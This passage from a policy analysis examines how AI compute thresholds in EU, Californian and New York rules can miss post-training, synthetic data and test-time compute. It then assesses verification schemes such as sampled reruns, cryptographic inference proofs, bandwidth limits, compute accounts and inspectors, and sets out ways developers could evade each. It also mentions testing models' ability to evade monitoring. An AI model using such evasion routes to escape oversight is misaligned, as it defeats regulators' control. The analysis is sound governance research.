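| Training on the data it keeps | B | 0.9 |
| Generating rollouts | B | 1.2 |
| Updating the weights from rollouts | B | 0.9 |
| Total | | 12.0 |

Each stage is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10^25. If A and B were one company, it would clearly have to notify the Commission. The guidelines treat everything a developer does after the start of its large pretraining run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

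If two companies are involved, A has nothing to notify because its base model is below the threshold. B has duties only if it has changed the model enough to become the provider of a new one. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. B used as much compute as A, so it seems to be well above that level.

However, the guidelines define training compute in two ways. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, they count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. For other models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which on a natural reading excludes generating synthetic data and rollouts. A's model is below the threshold, so the narrow definition could apply to B's test. B then used only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of A's total (30%). On that reading, B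 is not a provider, and nobody has to report a model that is 20% over the threshold.

The Commission would probably prefer the wider definition, because the narrow one defeats the purpose of counting cumulative compute. But its guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Two other details produce odd results. If B publishes its synthetic data, it can leave out the compute used to generate that data. Its total then falls to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, though the model is the same. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that finds the data online, but not for the one that generated it. The second detail is that if A keeps its compute secret and B can't estimate it, the test for B drops to a third of 10^23 FLOP. B's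 compute is 54 times that, even on the narrow definition.

If every figure is multiplied by ten to test the American rules, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 9 × 10^25 without the writing of synthetic data. California's statute doesn't settle whether that writing counts, so it is unclear whether the model is a frontier model there. Even if it is, on a literal reading the law covers neither A nor B, because each used 6 × 10^25 operations and a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 to train the model. New York's original clause on distillation would have helped only if the model that wrote B's data was itself a frontier model.

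Such cases are realistic. If Cursor's 85% figure for Composer 2.5 is a share of operations, the model's additional training was 17 times the EU's one-third threshold. Its total training compute would then exceed 10^25 FLOP if the base model took more than 1.5 × 10^24.

### Test-time compute and other gaps

None of these thresholds includes test-time compute. The EU's count stops at deployment, and the American ones cover only training. Using a hundred times more compute to answer each question therefore doesn't change a model's official total. The US rule on rented chips does include chips used to serve users, but it applies to data centres, not models.

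Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), criticises training thresholds on the same grounds as Ord. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A model below the threshold can therefore reach what was then the frontier, but the example doesn't show how much longer thinking contributed, because R1 had also been through extensive reinforcement learning and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute.

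Caparelli Piochi also points out that a safety test at a fixed inference budget can miss what the model does with a larger one. Auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they do see may not reflect what determined the answer. Agents make both problems worse, since a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model.

The proposed remedies are to declare the largest reasoning budget available per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the reasoning in high-risk uses. A per-call limit is a poor measure of an agent that makes hundreds of calls, so the tests would have to cover whole tasks. Whole-task tests would also reveal abilities that came from uncounted training. Caparelli Piochi accepts that declarations work only where the developer controls the servers, which excludes most use of open weights, and that the remedies don't cover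 distillation.

The poster's conclusion that deployment has "superseded" rules based on training is stronger than the evidence supports. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and concluded that training thresholds remain viable if they account for the gains from longer thinking.

Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, raises three issues. One is that some training compute adds far more capability than the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the base model's pretraining compute, so under a rule that adds the two, o1's total would be only slightly higher than the base model's. Part of the gain came from longer answers, though, and if Ord is right about the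 returns to reinforcement learning, such large gains from so little compute were largely limited to its first years.

Adding up pretraining and post-training compute also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train the "teacher" models from which smaller models are distilled. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pretraining budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not the compute used to train teachers. But counting a teacher's training in full would put every small model distilled from a large one over the threshold, however weak it was.

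A deployed model's abilities also depend on its tools and inference budget. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by giving them access to files and other software, without any further training.

### When frontier models fall below the line

The gaps matter less if frontier models are far above the threshold, because they would exceed it even with a fifth of their compute left out. Many apparently aren't that far above it, since Kaplan says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations and, according to backslashN, that many took considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so California's decision to count that training doesn't bring these models within the law. Most of the 2026 Claude models are therefore probably not frontier models as California defines them, though some advanced the frontier.

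Anthropic is still covered if any of its models exceeds the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that better methods might now produce an equally capable model with 10^26. If so, a developer could soon match one of 2026's best models while staying under California's threshold.

The EU's lower threshold is safer in this respect, but a threshold that low attracts the opposite complaint. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25. He said that the leading models were at about 10^27, 100 times higher, and that the threshold would burden smaller developers. Two days later, Kaplan's figure showed that some models at or near the frontier are within a factor of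 ten of 10^25.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to count cumulative compute consistently. California could name synthetic data in its definition and say that a developer's total includes the compute used to produce the weights it starts from. The EU could apply its wider definition to companies that modify someone else's model. These changes would cover the two-company example but would still rely on developers to report honestly.

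MIRI's draft treaty instead sets a separate limit for post-training. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight above 10^22. It would prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, so a developer couldn't avoid the main limit by starting from an existing model. Company B's reinforcement learning, at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the smaller version of the example, would be 21 times the post-training limit.

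The separate limit deals with the gap in counting, but a limit that low is much harder to enforce because violations are harder to detect. At 10% of top speed, 116 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in 100 days. That many chips would fit in an ordinary building, and they equal just over seven of the 16-chip groups that the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

Other proposals apply the threshold to developers. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial test addresses much of Sacks's objection. A covered company would have to report on the risks of its models at least every six months, including any substantially riskier models that it uses only internally. Most arguments about how to count a particular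 model would then matter little.

The spending test could still miss smaller companies. If chips cost $2 an hour and run at 10% of top speed when generating and 40% when training, company B's share of the smaller example costs about $26 million. Even the version ten times larger costs $260 million, well below the test's threshold. Another option is to measure a company's total compute use rather than its revenue or spending.

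A rule could also use a measurement of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that this would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures from Kaplan in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The tests used different settings, so small differences mean little. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

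Anthropic would rather test the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, and also track how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal work. Capability tests don't depend on where the training took place or what kind it was. Their disadvantage is that a developer can run them only once the model exists, whereas it can estimate compute before training begins. The results also depend on how much inference and which tools the testers allow.

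### Thresholds as a first filter

Epoch AI argues that compute thresholds can be useful even if they misclassify some models, because they only need to pick out which models deserve a closer look. Developers decide in advance roughly how much compute a model will get, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on compute.

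Under EU law, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. California's law has no comparable way to cover an individual capable model below its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

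The defence is more convincing for models on the market than for those kept internal. If a developer releases a strong model with a low official compute total, outsiders can test it and the Commission can act. A model used only for the company's own research may never reach outside testers, and EU duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. If such a model's official total wrongly falls below the threshold, regulators may have no other reason to examine it.

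## Can checks on inference close the gap?

If operators had to prove that their chips run only approved models, they would find it hard to disguise reinforcement learning as serving users, because training keeps changing the model that writes the rollouts. They could still generate synthetic training data undetected, since an approved model can write it. The tools for such proof exist only as prototypes, but developers could start keeping detailed records of their chip use much sooner.

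Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses "inference-only verification" to mean mechanisms meant to establish that monitored chips only run inference on permitted models. These checks examine a model's output, whereas a power meter shows only how heavily the chips are being used. Models with different weights compute different numbers from the same prompt, and a verifier can look for that difference.

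### Rerunning a sample of answers

The operator first registers each permitted model by giving the verifier a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. While the chips work, devices on the network cables (network taps) record their inputs and outputs. The verifier later picks a random sample of the recorded requests, has them rerun on the registered model, and compares the results. The verifier must choose the sample after the operator has sent its answers, because otherwise the operator could use the registered model for only those requests.

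As with random chip inspections, a small sample is enough to expose a large run. A verifier that checks one answer in 10,000 has a 95% chance of catching at least one answer from an unregistered model once the model has produced 30,000. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 rollouts per update, so a verifier would probably catch a similar run after about eight updates. Rerunning one answer in 10,000 adds only about 0.01% to the operator's computation. Recording the traffic and keeping the software reproducible probably take more resources.

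Deciding what counts as a match is harder. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a model can answer the same prompt differently because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and because a mixture-of-experts model may send a token to different experts. *TOPLOC* describes a method that allows for such differences. The method stores a compact fingerprint of the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. In tests on several types of chip, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. Prime Intellect used it to check the rollouts that volunteers submitted for INTELLECT-2.

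Rerunning also requires giving a machine the weights and the customers' prompts, so the operator risks leaks if the verifier controls that machine. If the operator controls it instead, the verifier can't be sure what it ran.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

Cryptography offers a way around this problem. The operator commits to a set of weights and later produces a mathematical proof that those weights generated a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

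Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The overhead per chip was about 72x compared with running the model normally, and about 94x at the heaviest load tested. This is a large improvement, since proofs of this kind used to be many orders of magnitude slower than inference.

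Proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, so no company would prove every answer, but proving a sample is practical. Suppose a service with a model of this size answers 300 million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long. At the speeds in the test, it needs about 450 H100s to generate the answers. Four more H100s could prove one answer in 10,000, or 30,000 a day. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, so six 24-thread processors could check them all. Long rollouts would take longer to prove. A rollout of 65,536 tokens would take one H100 about ten minutes, even if the time per token stayed the same.

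The software still needs scrutiny. FlashProve's designers wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it could expose the operator's secrets, but it shouldn't cause a sound checking program to accept a false proof.

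Some chips can also attest to the code they are running, a feature known as confidential computing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protection is weak against someone with physical access and advanced equipment. Current versions are typically unsuitable for running the largest models.

### Computation that produces no answers

Even if every recorded answer comes from a permitted model, the chips may have done other work between answers. For example, if a server can write 1,000 tokens per second but its verified answers account for only 600, the verifier doesn't know whether it spent the other 40% of its time idle or training. Power readings alone could miss a large amount of hidden work.

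*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures that could accompany rerunning answers. Inspectors could unplug the cables between racks, limit each rack's remaining bandwidth with simple devices, and periodically erase a cluster's memory to delete saved copies of a covert training run.

These measures affect pretraining and reinforcement learning very differently. If each rack could exchange only 10 megabytes per second with the outside, sending the 2 TB of gradients for a trillion-parameter model once would take more than two days. Compression would shorten this considerably, though it would impair learning somewhat at that scale. A typical reinforcement learning update of 7.5 GB would arrive in about 12 minutes, which is fast enough for many runs. A bandwidth limit that severely slows pretraining may therefore hardly slow the generation of rollouts.

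Erasing memory would do more, because the rack would then reload the registered weights, and a generator would again need every change made since that version. Late in a long run, those changes could approach the size of a full 500 GB copy, which would take 14 hours to arrive. These estimates are based on published update sizes. The effect of erasing memory would also depend on how often inspectors could practically do it on a working cluster.

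### Which kinds of training would pass?

None of the published tests applies a complete system of this kind to a reinforcement learning run or a synthetic data programme, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from how each kind of work uses a model.

| Work on monitored chips | Do the answers match a registered model? | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating weights | It produces no answers | Only through limits on undeclared computation |
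| Rollouts from a changing model | No | Probably, after a few updates |
| Rollouts from a fixed, registered model | Yes | No |
| Synthetic data, or answers used for distillation | Yes | No |
| Longer thinking for users | Yes | No, because the rule permits it |

During reinforcement learning, a generator has to load new weights throughout the run, so its answers stop matching those of the registered version. The difference may be tiny at first, since a single update changes few weights. A method that tolerates rounding differences could miss it, but one that requires an exact match should not. The difference has to grow over hundreds of updates unless the model learns very little.

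This would close the gap that lets a developer generate rollouts on its declared chips and hide only a small trainer. The developer could no longer run the trainer's latest model on the declared chips without risking detection.

The developer could register every new version instead. Calculating a hash is quick, but FlashProve needs about 39 minutes to commit to a new set of weights, and INTELLECT-3's training produced a new set every 25 minutes. Several machines could share the work, or the developer could register hashes first and prove a few answers later. In both cases, the verifier would see a stream of slightly different models and know that training was under way, so the rules would have to specify whether this is allowed.

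*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each model version with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything but safety tests. Continuing to train a version's own weights doesn't count as internal use, so rollouts for that training would presumably be exempt. Using the same version to generate training data for another model probably would not be.

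A developer could also keep the generator fixed, collecting rollouts from a permitted model, training on them elsewhere, and asking for approval only when the rollouts had become too stale to be useful. Published runs tolerate a lag of 1 to 32 updates, so the developer would need approval repeatedly. If each approval took weeks, reinforcement learning would become slow rounds of training on filtered answers.

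**Synthetic data.** Training examples written by a permitted model will all pass the check, as will answers that a customer uses for distillation. Rerunning the inference would only confirm that the permitted model wrote the text.

Controlling where the answers go would be difficult because a service exists to send text out, and text takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, a data set of 100 billion tokens is 400 GB, which fits on one portable drive. The 4 billion tokens that are enough for some kinds of distillation take up 16 GB. A verifier who reads the prompts might notice thousands of attempts at the same problems, but this would require reading customers' messages, and companies also run the same problems many times in routine tests.

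Even a small share of unmonitored chips could later do a substantial amount of training on the data. Suppose that inspectors monitored 98.5% of China's estimated 1.12 million advanced chips, and that all the chips performed like H100s. The other 17,000 chips could perform 5.8 × 10^25 operations of training in 100 days at 40% of their top speed. If the developer trained on only a tenth of the synthetic text it generated, generating all of the text would take another 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The monitored chips could do that work openly, and about a fifth of them could finish it in the same 100 days at 10% of their top speed.

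### Should inference come first?

The 98.5% figure comes from AI 2040's *Plan A*, which relies on these tools. In this scenario, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that American auditors would have access to sites holding at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would have the same access in the United States. Other auditors at the chip factories would make sure new chips went to those sites.

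According to Lui, the plan would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. One argument for this order is that it makes a pause on training cheaper. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With checks on inference, the data centres could go back to serving customers during the pause.

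Inference is also easier to check than training, because the weights stay fixed and each answer can be rerun alone, whereas each step of training depends on all the steps before it. Developers have their own reasons to support these checks. Proof of which model is running lets customers confirm that they are getting the model they pay for, and helps a company notice if an intruder or employee has altered it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this use as technically feasible and commercially useful, and lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research.

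Lui doesn't dispute that inference-only verification is worth developing, but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it. The alternative is training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers this arguably technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

The disagreement is largely about which rule governments will adopt. Inference-only verification suits a complete halt. If governments instead agree on a slower pace or a limit on each run, many chips will be training legally, and a tool that can only confirm that chips are not training will be useless for monitoring those chips. The recent American proposals mostly aim to slow development without stopping it, which supports Lui's caution. Synthetic data is another reason for caution, since a verifier who checks only inference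 will never examine the training run that uses the data.

### Accounting for all compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to account for everything a company's chips do. The aim is to move computation away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, the share for such research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while service to customers rises to 51%. The procedure has four steps:

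1. The company logs every job, including the chips, the time, the person or account responsible, and the GPU-hours used.
2. It converts the hours for different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
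4. An outside auditor checks the result.

For a research job, the log also has to record the code, the data sets and any other jobs that job started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used in training. The company also keeps a transcript, unless the customer's agreement forbids storing the text. Accounts without transcripts would be an obvious place to hide rollouts, so an auditor would have to confirm that those customers are real.

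These accounts would include the two activities hardest to recognise from outside. Dean and Larsen class reinforcement learning rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and staff use of coding agents, and then divide internal inference by purpose. They count generating and filtering data as capabilities work. They put answers to customers that the company later trains on in a separate category, which makes up 2% of compute in one example.

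Sorting jobs by purpose is the difficult part, and Dean and Larsen accept that no precise definition exists. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Some jobs would still be hard to classify. The same coding agent may repair both a customer's website and the company's training software, and a safety evaluation produces transcripts that would make good training data. The correct log entry for "feeds into training?" can also change, because a company can store text for months before deciding to train on it. The original entry is then wrong unless the company goes back and corrects it.

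Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade it. This estimate is for a proposed system and isn't based on a trial audit. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, auditors could distinguish a company that uses 20% of its compute on capabilities from one that uses 66%, but they couldn't rule out a single large run. For a company with chips equivalent to 3 million H100s, 6% is equivalent to 180,000 H100s, more than the 116,000 that an inefficient programme of 10^26 FLOP would need for 100 days.

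Dean and Larsen worry most about two evasions, misclassified research and computation done outside the company. Outside computation could easily arise in reinforcement learning, since specialist firms already run generators for their customers, as Fireworks AI did for Cursor. An auditor would need those firms' records too. Executives might also lie, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the accounts where false statements carry real penalties, such as financial disclosures.

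*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a simpler version in August. Companies would have to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. With limited exceptions, they would publish all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the work was really safety research. But auditors would still have to find out whether any of the answers to customers became training data.

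### What could start now?

| Approach | What developers would have to provide | State of the tools in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning answers | Registered weights, recorded traffic, reproducible software | Pilot system under construction |
| Proving answers | Committed weights, extra chips to produce proofs | Public prototype |
| Compute accounts | A log of every job, transcripts, access for auditors | Detailed proposal that needs no new hardware |
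| Resident inspectors | Access to offices, messages, code and chip records | No new technology needed |

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot for rerunning answers with network taps on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools on racks of H100 servers and publishes the failures too. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups building such technology, estimates that Plan A's tools will take one or two years. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, however, the author knew of no prototype that met the required thresholds and considered it an open question whether governments could introduce such checks quickly.

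Compute accounts could begin sooner, because companies probably already record much of the information to schedule jobs and bill customers. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the accounts as part of the safety frameworks that California's law requires. An auditor can also demand explanations and interview staff, which no network tap can do. But the method relies on the company to log its jobs honestly, and would miss any chips the company left out.

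AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for privacy-preserving tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could trace a data set from the model that generated it to the training run that used it, which checks on inference can't do. But the companies would have to let a rival country's inspectors read their most valuable research.
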